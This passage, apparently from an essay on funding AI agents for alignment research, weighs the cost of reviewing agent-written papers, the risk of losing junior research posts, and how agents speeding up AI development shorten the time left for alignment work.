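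The time needed to check the research grows quickly with the budget. At $3,000 per project, the sum in the NeurIPS test, $10 million would pay for the AI models in more than 3,300 six-day projects. If an expert took two days to review each one, the reviews would take about 30 years of full-time work. AI reviewers could reject many of the weak papers first, since they found many of the same faults as the human experts in that test. But they might miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the papers, so people would still have to check at least some of the papers the AI reviewers approved.

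The MATS interviews from late 2025 suggest that agents already help experienced staff more than junior staff. Senior engineers could see when AI-written code was poorly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste and good judgement. The interviews were about engineering and weren't a controlled comparison, but they fit what Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found about agents' judgement.

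Automation could make the shortage of senior researchers worse. Junior researchers learn partly by running experiments for someone who corrects their mistakes. If agents take over that work, employers will have less reason to hire juniors, and fewer people will gain the experience needed to supervise the agents. Funders could pay for junior posts as training, even when an agent could do the immediate work more cheaply. These posts would be very valuable unless agents soon acquire good judgement, in which case the money would be wasted.

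Funders also have to consider how much agents speed up AI development, because AI companies are buying the same kind of labour. In the earlier example, alignment needed ten more years of research and dangerous AI was eight years away, so researchers would have finished 80% of the work. If agents double the speed of AI development, dangerous AI will be four years away. In that time, alignment researchers would finish 40% of the work without agents and about 69% with the speed-up in the table. Paying for agents would be well worth it in that case, but alignment would still be further from ready than if nobody had used them.
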